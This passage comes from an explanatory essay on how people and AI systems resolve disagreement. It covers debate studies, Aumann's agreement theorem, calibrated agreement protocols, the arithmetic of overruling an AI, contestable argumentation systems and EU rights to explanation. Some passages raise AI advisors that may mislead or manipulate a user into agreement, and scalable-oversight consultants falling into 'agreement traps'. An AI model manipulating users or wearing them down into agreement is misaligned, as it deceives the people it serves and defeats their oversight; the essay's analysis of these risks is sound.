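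| Questions and advocates | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with a single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human advocates | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden story, AI advocates | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI advocates | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Little-known science and technology, AI advocates | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

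In the COVID-19 study, debate was especially good at protecting correct beliefs. Among people with mainstream views, answers went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single advisor and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Skeptics also became more accurate after debates, but their advantage over skeptics who questioned a single advisor was small and not statistically significant.

The comparison by Carro and colleagues does not clearly favor debate. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower than the other and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the other group's, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of roughly 90 and 80 people. A score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

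Both studies made the single advisor wrong half the time, which few people would accept in practice. Rahman and colleagues' results imply that people reached the right answer 84% of the time when the advisor was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better advisor, they would be more accurate with it than with debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate therefore makes most sense in the situations its inventors had in mind, where nobody knows how reliable the advisor is or where it may have a reason to mislead.

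The judges' accuracy doesn't measure understanding here either, because the researchers assigned the advocates their positions, and the arguments didn't explain how an AI had reached its own conclusion.

### Arguing to persuade and arguing to agree

Advocates in a debate have to defend their side to the end. Educational researchers have studied what changes when people who disagree try to reach a consensus instead. *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise* (Felton and Crowell, 2022) reviews this work. In a 2009 study by Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert, middle school science students who sought consensus showed better learning and critical reasoning than those who tried to persuade each other.

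A 2015 analysis of the students' discussions suggests why. Students seeking consensus more often revised their arguments after a partner's criticism. They discussed each claim for longer and sometimes added points to the view they opposed. Students trying to persuade were more likely to exchange claims and counterarguments without responding to what their partner had said.

Felton and Crowell then compared the two goals among people with different levels of experience. They formed 157 pairs of people who disagreed about capital punishment and had them discuss it in an online chat before writing an essay. About half the participants were first-year college students, and the rest were law students and doctoral students in science. The researchers classified each move in the conversations and calculated the share that served each purpose.

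Pairs told to reach consensus spent more of the conversation summarizing their progress and accepting or qualifying positions, which is partly just evidence that they followed the instructions. First-year students made more new claims when they were trying to persuade, often instead of answering their partners. The goal made little difference to how many claims the experienced group made. Whatever their goal, experienced arguers more often asked their partners to elaborate and restated their partners' arguments. One of them, whom Felton and Crowell call Yasmin, was trying to persuade her partner but twice adjusted her own argument in response to a good point. So people can try to persuade a partner while still listening to her, but inexperienced people may need a different goal to do that. The study didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether these differences helped anyone understand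 the issue better.

When two people seek consensus, they look for a conclusion they can share, and a good objection from either is a reason to change it. This differs from persuasion because neither has a conclusion that they must defend, and from agreeing to disagree, where both can understand each other's reasons and keep their original conclusions. An AI system could seek consensus only if it could revise its own conclusion, which the robot in DR-Arg can't do.

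People who want to agree may also do so too quickly. Felton and Crowell cite a 2010 study by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz in which trying to persuade made undergraduates more competitive but also led them to reason more critically. In another study they cite, people who aimed for agreement in conversation and focused on what they had in common became prone to accept ideas without examining them.

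Carro and colleagues saw something similar when they had three copies of an AI model judge a debate and then discuss it. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time when the panel didn't have to agree, and 54% of the time when it did. In the panels that had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% before the discussion to 44% after it.

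## When agreement is the better goal

Pressure to agree can make judgments worse, but settling for disagreement has drawbacks too, especially when somebody has to act. The woman with dark urine will get treatment for anemia or for leukemia. If she has anemia and her doctor treats her for leukemia, the doctor has served her badly, even with a perfect understanding of the AI's reasons.

### What the doctor is asking for

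Bodlović and colleagues doubt that such a consultation is mainly an explanation dialogue at all. They set out the conversation about this patient in six steps:

| Step | Speaker | What is said | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | Why does the patient have these symptoms? | Request for explanation |
| 2 | AI | Because of hemolytic anemia with a respiratory infection | Explanation |
| 3 | Doctor | Why anemia? Leukemia also explains the urine, fever and cough | Request for justification |
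| 4 | AI | Anemia is the best explanation of the symptoms | Argument |
| 5 | Doctor | Why is it better than leukemia? | Request for justification |
| 6 | AI | Leukemia doesn't explain the absence of blasts or the presence of panagglutinin | Argument |

In step 2 the AI uses the diagnosis to explain the symptoms, but from step 3 onward it uses the symptoms as evidence for the diagnosis. It still discusses what explains the symptoms, but only to justify choosing anemia over leukemia. A protocol that ends as soon as the doctor understands the diagnosis ends too early if she wants to know whether the diagnosis is right.

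Bodlović and colleagues also think that understanding is too easy to achieve. On some philosophical accounts, people can understand something through a false theory, so a wrong diagnosis could still help a doctor make sense of real symptoms. People can also reach understanding through careless reasoning. Suppose a diagnostician ignores a symptom that points away from anemia, and the symptom happens to be misleading. She may understand why the patient has anemia, but her diagnosis wasn't justified, because she had no good reason to ignore the symptom.

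Bodlović and colleagues then consider a case that favors understanding. An AI diagnoses one patient correctly and on good medical grounds, but it would misdiagnose anyone with different symptoms. Such luck normally counts against justification, but the doctor may not care, because she has only this patient to treat. They conclude that understanding and justification both matter only as means to the true diagnosis, and they recommend inquiry as the usual model for the conversation.

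This objection shows that understanding isn't the final goal of a diagnosis. The doctor still needs it, because she can't check a justification she doesn't understand. To assess step 6, she has to know why missing blasts count against leukemia and what she should have concluded if the lab had found some. Otherwise she is taking the AI's word for it. Bodlović and colleagues grant that a doctor sometimes needs this kind of understanding to evaluate the evidence.

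She also needs to know whether the AI received the findings she based her own diagnosis on. She would learn this from a faithful explanation, but not from steps 3 to 6.

An inquiry also requires more of the AI than persuasion does, because any participant, including the AI, may turn out to be wrong. In the sample dialogue by Shaheen and colleagues, a psychologist, a general practitioner and an endocrinologist discuss a woman with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. The psychologist first suggests depression. The endocrinologist says her dry skin and family history of autoimmune disease suggest an underactive thyroid, and the psychologist replies that this might be right. His willingness to change his mind allows the experts to reach a shared diagnosis, though he later refuses to close the discussion until the others have responded to a blood test he proposed. He agrees to close after one calls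 the test sensible and the other calls it unnecessary.

### Aumann's theorem

There is a famous mathematical argument that rational people should not settle for disagreement. The game theorist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if the following conditions hold:

- They have the same prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either received any private information.
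- Each updates these probabilities correctly on the information she receives.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Telling each other is enough if they trust each other.

The user and the AI may have quite different evidence, and they don't have to reveal it. Suppose a patient has exactly one of nine equally likely conditions, numbered 1 to 9, and only conditions 3 and 4 require surgery. The doctor learns from her examination whether the condition is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. The AI learns from its scan whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each knows which groups the other can distinguish, but not the other's result.

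The patient has condition 1. The doctor therefore knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and puts the probability of surgery at 1/3. The AI knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and puts the probability at 1/2. They take turns stating their probabilities:

| Statement | What it rules out | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, for which she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| AI: 1/2 | 5 and 6, for which it would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
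| Doctor: 1/3 again | 4, for which she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| AI: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1 to 3 |

The third statement, where the doctor repeats 1/3, is important because it lets the AI rule out condition 4. If the patient had condition 4, the doctor would have started with the group {4, 5, 6}. The AI's answer of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, so she would now be certain that the patient needed surgery. Since she isn't, the AI moves from 1/2 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth because the patient doesn't need surgery.

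The proof starts with the set of states that common knowledge leaves open, which here is {1, 2, 3}. This set is made up of whole groups that the first person can distinguish. She assigns the event the same probability, q₁, in each group, so its probability over the whole set is also q₁. The set is also made up of whole groups that the second person can distinguish, so by the same reasoning the probability is q₂. Under a shared prior, an event has only one probability over a given set, so q₁ = q₂.

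Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". On this view, an honest user who ignores the AI's probability discards evidence, and so does an AI that ignores the user's.

In 1982 the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two such people, if each can distinguish only finitely many groups, will reach agreement just by exchanging probabilities. They also showed that the two can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they agree. A protocol that lets people leave when they seem to be getting nowhere could therefore end the exchange one round before they would have agreed. DR-Arg even forbids repeating an argument, although a repetition settled the matter in the example above. The comparison is loose, because participants in DR-Arg exchange arguments,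 not probabilities.

Real people would probably miss the point of the doctor's third statement. Geanakoplos lists failing to notice when nothing happens as a common error in processing information. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a similar problem, in which someone hears that the other person's probability is now 70% and has no idea what that implies. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis to reach agreement, which is what explanations are for.

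Even perfect reasoners can agree too soon. Suppose a drug is dangerous exactly when two tests give different results, and all combinations of results are equally likely. The doctor has one result and the AI has the other. Each puts the probability of danger at 1/2, so they have no disagreement to discuss. If they told each other their results, they would know for certain whether the drug is dangerous. *Collaborative Prediction*, a paper on agreement between people and models, gives this example using two bits.

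### When the assumptions fail

The assumption of a shared prior is the most doubtful. Suppose the AI starts by thinking that condition 3 is four times as likely as each of the others. After the exchange, both know that the patient has condition 1, 2 or 3. The doctor still puts the probability of surgery at 1/3, but the AI puts it at 4/6, or 2/3. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning or can learn anything more from the other's numbers.

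The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but he thought they might also suspect each other of systematic errors. He added that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate".

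If two parties share a prior, the number of messages they need to agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows only with 1/(δε²), however complicated the subject. For parties without a shared prior, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated a bound for a single task of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. A medical record with 50 yes-or-no entries has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a million billion, so the guarantee would be useless in practice. The bound also assumes unlimited computing power, and Nayebi found further exponential slowdowns for parties with limited computing power and noisy messages.

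He proves that the parties can find a common prior with high probability. Finding one settles the disagreement, but at least one party has to change its starting assumptions. A doctor may have no reason to do this just because the AI starts from different assumptions.

The theorem also applies only to probabilities, so it doesn't resolve disagreements about values. Suppose a doctor and a patient both put the chance that the patient needs surgery at 1/3. Operating is then the better choice only if missing a necessary surgery would be more than twice as bad as performing an unnecessary one. The doctor and patient can disagree about whether it would be, even if they agree on every probability.

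### Agreement protocols for people and models

A doctor and a neural network cannot realistically be expected to be ideal reasoners with a shared prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only that both parties be well calibrated. Each day a new case arrives. The model states a probability, the human answers with her own, and they take turns until the two numbers are within ε of each other. Then both learn the outcome.

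The condition, called conversation calibration, requires that the event happen on half of the days when the AI said 70% and the doctor then answered 50%. Her answers must also match how often the event happens for every other pair of numbers and in every later round, and the AI must meet the corresponding condition on its own turns. Each only has to take account of the other's latest number, not reason perfectly about the whole conversation.

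If both meet the condition, then over a long enough series of cases they agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a share δ of the days. This is because every substantial disagreement makes the predictions more accurate. On the days when the doctor answers 70% with 50%, her number is right on average, so moving to it reduces the mean squared error by (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.04. As long as the parties still differ by at least ε on a share δ of the days, each round reduces the overall error by at least δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

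The final predictions are therefore more accurate than either party's first ones, and long conversations improve them more than short ones. This is a better reason to seek agreement than the fact that people like to agree. But with ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem's worst-case bound is 1,000 rounds of conversation. Real conversations might be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In another version, the parties exchange recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, instead of probabilities. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is nearly as good as its own. The bound on the number of rounds falls to 1/(εδ), which is 100 in the same example. The value of an action depends on the human's own utility function, a numerical measure of how good she considers each result. This suits an AI that helps a patient get what she wants, but it only works if the AI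 knows what that is.

Collina and colleagues can make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but they can't do the same for the doctor. Their guarantee fails if she keeps repeating a badly calibrated number, or if she drifts toward the AI's number out of deference. They also assume both parties act in good faith.

An agreed prediction may still be worse than one based on everything both parties know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the agreed prediction matches the best predictor of a certain type, such as the best linear function of both parties' information. Roughly, whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one party's information must improve on it a little by itself. The drug with two tests fails this requirement because neither result helps without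 the other, so the doctor and the AI have to exchange the results themselves rather than just their predictions.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation calibration on pairs of AI agents, but not with human users. Each agent saw half of a small maze, and they took turns advising on the next move. For three of the four language models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than just naming a move. The researchers then trained a simple program on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities. On 30 other mazes, the correction at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds for all four models.

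Part of this gain was easy to get, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A rule of distrusting the other two moves did about as well as the trained correction for one model and slightly worse for GPT-5.

In a separate test with small models trained on the mazes, Shi and colleagues deliberately made the agents overconfident and pulled each report toward the previous speaker's. Performance collapsed over the rounds, but correcting each report in light of the previous one restored nearly all of it. Similarly, a doctor who echoes the AI's number gives it nothing to learn from, however quickly they agree. A hospital could in principle correct her stated probabilities in the same way, if it had enough past cases with known outcomes.

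When these agents shared their full responses instead of probabilities, they solved almost no mazes, although one of the two models in this test could solve more than 85% alone when it saw the whole maze. People may do better with reasons than these models did, but given this result, we should not assume that a longer explanation helps.

Two parties can also easily agree without being right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two pairs of AI consultants reached consensus in at least 96% of cases. The paper distinguishes consensus on the truth from "agreement traps", which were more common in the pair of Claude and GPT models than in the other pair. The rate of agreement alone would not have shown this difference.

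### When overruling the AI pays

In most current products the AI doesn't revise its answer through an exchange of probabilities. It gives an answer, and the user accepts or overrules it. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. Someone who accepts everything is then also right with probability p. A user who accepts a share a of the right answers and rejects a share r of the wrong ones is right with probability pa + (1 − p)r. She does better than full acceptance only if

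pa + (1 − p)r > p, or equivalently (1 − p)r > p(1 − a).

The left side of the second inequality is the share of cases in which she correctly overrules the AI, and the right side is the share in which she wrongly overrules it. Her disagreement therefore helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

Suppose she accepts 90% of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, she wrongly rejects 8 answers, so to do better than accepting everything she must catch more than 8 of the 20 mistakes, and r must exceed 0.4. If the AI is right in 95 cases, she wrongly rejects 9.5 answers on average and has only 5 mistakes to catch, so she would do better to accept everything even if she caught all 5. With a at 0.9, this happens when p exceeds 1/(2 − a), or about 91%.

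| AI's accuracy (p) | Share of mistakes she must catch if a = 0.9 | Share of right answers she can afford to reject if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More than 15% | Less than 33% |
| 80% | More than 40% | Less than 12.5% |
| 90% | More than 90% | Less than 5.6% |
| 95% | Impossible | Less than 2.6% |
| 99% | Impossible | Less than 0.5% |

People in the experiments did not always meet this condition. In the loan study, participants would have had to reject more than 35% of the AI's wrong answers to do better than if they had accepted everything. They rejected only 16%. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did meet the condition. If their acceptance and correction rates stayed the same, they would no longer meet it once the AI was right more than about 81% of the time.

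The best practical argument for aiming at agreement is that, as AI systems improve, most users will do worse if they often disagree with the systems. An explanation that leaves users free to disagree without helping them judge when to do so may therefore make their decisions worse.

Users can still have good reason to overrule a very accurate system. Suppose a doctor works with an AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases. If she overrules it in three cases and is right in two of those, 96 of the 100 decisions are correct. To do this, she needs to recognize the few cases where she has important information that the AI lacks. Collina, Goel and colleagues give the example of a patient's reaction to touch, which is hard to enter into a model. An explanation that shows what information the AI used helps her find those cases, so understanding remains useful at high accuracy, but for a narrower purpose.

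The relevant p is the AI's accuracy on cases like the one at hand, not its overall average. Bodlović and colleagues mention diagnostic software trained on data about white men, which would be risky to use on patients who are mostly Black women. A system that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 70% of the time for such a group. A doctor who accepts 90% of its right answers would then need to catch only a little over 23% of its mistakes to be right more often than the system.

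When there are more than two possible answers, the user's task is harder, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps only if she then finds the right one. Her task becomes easier if she can tell the AI what it missed and have it revise its answer.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one. Leaving room for disagreement is then better on average if k(1 − p)r > p(1 − a). If the AI is 95% accurate, a user who accepts 90% of its right answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 80% of its wrong ones (r = 0.8) should keep judging for herself if k is more than about 2.4. For a missed cancer, k could well be higher than that. If the disagreement is about what to value, the AI's accuracy doesn't settle it, because no outcome will show who was right.

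The condition also assumes that the AI's mistakes are accidental and not attempts at manipulation. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the user agreed because of manipulation or a good-faith explanation. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. The only restriction is that if either party states complete certainty, the other must agree at once. Their result covers an expert who never changes his opinion while the other person wavers and finally gives in. An auditor who saw only the probabilities could not tell whether an AI had taught the user something or worn her down. The auditor would have to check the reasons the AI gave.

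A high p doesn't relieve the user of responsibility either. A doctor can defend her decision by saying the system is right 95% of the time, and for a routine case this may be a good defence. But the defence is the same for every patient, so no patient can learn from it why the diagnosis fits their case, which they would need to know to contest it. If the doctor has to answer for individual decisions, she needs reasons that apply to the individual case, even when she expects to agree with the AI.

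Finally, a and r can change. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis for years may lose the ability to spot a wrong one, and she may not notice if the system gets worse. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 80% after the hospital buys new scanners. A doctor with a at 0.9 and r at 0.6 would now be right 84% of the time, while one who accepted everything would be right 80% of the time. But if the first doctor had also acted on her own judgment when the system was 95% accurate, she would have been right only 88.5% of the time. A hospital could avoid much of that loss in accuracy by having doctors diagnose a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, and comparing both with the outcome. This would keep the doctors in practice and help the hospital notice if p had fallen.

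## What happens to the decision after a disagreement

A doctor who can still spot a wrong diagnosis also needs a way to get it corrected. DR-Arg doesn't provide one, because the explainer's knowledge base never changes, even when the explainer can't answer an objection. Other designs let the system revise its decision.

### Protocols in which either side may revise

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, designed a protocol that treats both parties alike. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and one of four tags. To choose the tag, a party compares the other's prediction and explanation with its own. Suppose an AI diagnoses anemia because the patient's blood contains no blasts:

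| Tag | When a party sends it | What the doctor might think |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify | It agrees with both the prediction and the explanation | It's anemia, and the missing blasts show it |
| Revise | It agrees with only one of them, and can change its own model in response | It's anemia. I relied on the antibody test, but I'll add the missing blasts to my reasons |
| Refute | It agrees with only one of them, and doesn't change its model | It's anemia, but the missing blasts prove little |
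| Reject | It agrees with neither | It's leukemia, and the missing blasts prove little |

The exchange is intelligible for the doctor if she sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject". Two-way intelligibility requires the same of the AI's messages.

This definition is closer to agreement than to understanding. A doctor may follow the AI's reasoning perfectly and still think that both the diagnosis and the reasons for it are wrong. She then has to send "reject", and the exchange counts as unintelligible for her. The "revise" tag is more useful because it records who changed their view.

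*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) tested the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, the model diagnosed 20 X-rays. A database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and another language model judged whether the explanations agreed. In the other experiment, Claude planned how to synthesize 20 small molecules, and a chemist from the research team responded. Two chemists with different levels of training then repeated the molecule task. Each session could last up to ten messages.

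| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Molecules, team's chemist | Molecules, less trained chemist | Molecules, more trained chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible in both directions | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| The model only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| The human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model often gave way. The zeros in the last row are less informative than they look, because the database could not revise anything and the row excludes sessions in which a chemist first refuted the model and later revised her own view. The model and the team's chemist agreed within three exchanges in eight sessions, and after some refuting and revising in another seven.

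Changing a decision in response to an objection improves it only if the objection is right. In the X-ray experiment, every objection counted as right because the researchers treated the database as correct. They also let the model revise its predictions only if this made it more accurate on a separate set of cases. They dropped that check with the two chemists, and Mestha and colleagues report that the human's replies could then be intelligible to the model without improving its performance. A system that accepts every objection is no more reliable than one that ignores them all, so a system needs some way to judge which objections are right.

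### Contestable AI

An AI system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and get mistakes corrected. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that this requires four things: an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress, meaning that the system can correct whatever the challenge shows to be wrong. DR-Arg has the first three but not redress.

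They give the example of a bank whose system follows three rules:

- An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks has continuous employment.
- An applicant with continuous employment gets the loan.
- An applicant without continuous employment doesn't get it.

The system refuses a woman who has a job but once took parental leave. She could contest the decision itself, whatever the reason for it, or contest the reasoning in her case by objecting that it penalizes people who take parental leave. A regulator who reads the rules could contest the whole model because its definition of continuous employment is too strict for everyone. Redress might mean adding an exception for parental leave or training to the first rule.

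What she can contest depends on what she learns from the explanation. If she learns only that career breaks counted against her, she can dispute the record of her breaks, but she may not discover the rule that treats parental leave as an interruption. Another common kind of explanation describes what people could change to get a different result. Leofante and colleagues object that this overlooks the possibility that the decision was wrong.

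They recommend computational argumentation, which represents information as arguments that attack or support one another. An objection is then one more argument, and the system can add it and recalculate. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a formula that shows how this works. Every argument has a base score v₀ between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the system considers any other arguments. If its attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

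A = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ).

The combined strength of its supporters, S, follows in the same way, and either is 0 if there are none. The argument's final strength is

- v₀ − v₀(A − S) if the attackers are stronger;
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A) if the supporters are stronger;
- v₀ if they are equally strong.

Suppose the bank's system starts with the claim "grant the loan" at 0.5 and grants any loan that ends up above 0.5. The applicant's job supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and her career break attacks it with 0.8. She objects that the break was parental leave, which attacks the argument about the break. The result depends on the base score of her objection:

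| Her objection | Strength of the career break argument | Strength of "grant the loan" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.40 | Refused |
| Base score 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.08 | 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.76 | Granted |
| Base score 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.64 | 0.5 − 0.5 · (0.64 − 0.6) = 0.48 | Refused |

The applicant gets the loan if her objection scores more than 0.25. If she sets the score herself, she can always get the loan, but if the bank's software sets it, the software can reject a good objection by giving it a low score. She can see the score, though, so she can dispute it too.

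The web application *ArgLLM-App* (2026) already works in a similar way for yes-or-no questions. A language model produces the arguments, and the application revises its assessment when a user changes them.

Such a correction may help only the person who asked for it. The next applicant who has taken parental leave would get the same refusal and have to make the same objection. Dejl and colleagues call this local contestability, and built a system, ArgEval, to make corrections last. For each possible decision, ArgEval uses a language model to draw up general arguments from guidelines, with conditions for when each applies. In their medical example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumor involves a critical brain area or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the system drops the arguments that don't apply and evaluates the rest.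 If a doctor corrects a general argument, the correction affects every later patient to whom it applies.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 fictional patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, and nine treatments. The best version matched 88.2% of the labels, which followed rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The language model used in that version matched 86.3% when it scored each treatment directly. The scoring was lenient because the ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" overlapped. Other versions did much worse, and the weakest matched 44.3%. The researchers think this is because any flaw in the general arguments affects every patient.

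A correction to one case also affects others. In one case study, contesting the result for one patient substantially improved overall performance. A mistaken correction would spread just as far, so a hospital should probably have someone review each correction before it affects other patients.

ArgEval's arguments faithfully explain its recommendation, because the system calculates the recommendation from them. But a language model wrote the arguments and assigned their scores, and the calculation doesn't show the model's reasons for the scores. A user can still change a score she thinks is wrong without knowing those reasons.

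### Who has the last word

How much contestability matters depends on who makes the decision. If the doctor decides and may ignore the AI, agreeing to disagree settles this patient's treatment. She treats him for leukemia, and the AI doesn't have to change its advice. But the AI will give the same advice to another doctor about the next patient, so if her objection was sound, the people who maintain the system should hear about it.

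For the loan applicant, agreeing to disagree means that the refusal stands. She may leave with an accurate account of the bank's reasons, which will help her to appeal. A closing move such as "understand" should therefore never count as giving up an appeal. The draw that Castagna and colleagues allow would show that her position has a coherent defense, but it wouldn't get her the loan either.

Sometimes neither side can act alone. Suppose the owner can't vacuum the kitchen without the robot, and the robot can't drive on the wet floor until she dries it. If they agree to disagree about whether to clean, the kitchen stays dirty, which is the outcome the robot recommended. Doing nothing usually favors one side, so people and systems that have to act together need a rule for deadlocks, such as asking a third party. They don't need to agree on everything. If the owner dries the floor, the robot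 no longer has a reason to skip the kitchen and could clean it while they still disagree about the party.

The person with formal authority over a decision doesn't always make it. A caseworker may be allowed to overrule a software score but have only a minute to spend on each file, so the score usually determines the outcome. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal then needs to know how the software produced the score.

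### Legal rights to explanation and challenge

European Union law deals mainly with people subject to someone else's decision. When a machine alone makes an important decision about a person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually gives that person the right to contest it, give their point of view, and demand that a human intervene. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

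The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the purpose of that information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

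The Court held that people have a right to this information mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons. Under the law, understanding therefore serves as preparation for a possible disagreement, and the ruling doesn't require the person to accept the result.

The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The law requires this explanation to be faithful. A sensible argument for refusing her the contract would not be enough if the agency had reached her score in some other way. If the real assessment differed from the one it described to her, the agency must explain the difference.

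An expert for the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. That would help her find an error in her data, but it might not reveal an unfair rule, which is the weakness Leofante and colleagues see in explanations that relate only inputs to outputs.

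A company may also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers most systems for credit scoring and hiring. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right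 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under a different annex, so the patient with suspected anemia probably couldn't rely on Article 86.

The article gives no right to contest the decision, so that right has to come from elsewhere, such as the GDPR or national law. BEUC, a European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must still enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

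Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date but postponed three sections on high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those sections will apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't cover it directly, but one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is high-risk in the sense of Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that the article refers to the list in Annex III and has its own application date. The amendment doesn't resolve this question.

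Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. If a bank keeps using a scoring system from 2026 without significant design changes, its customers may never gain a right to an explanation under Article 86. They would still have the GDPR, but its rules on automated decisions may not help an applicant if a bank employee genuinely weighed the score against other information before refusing the loan.
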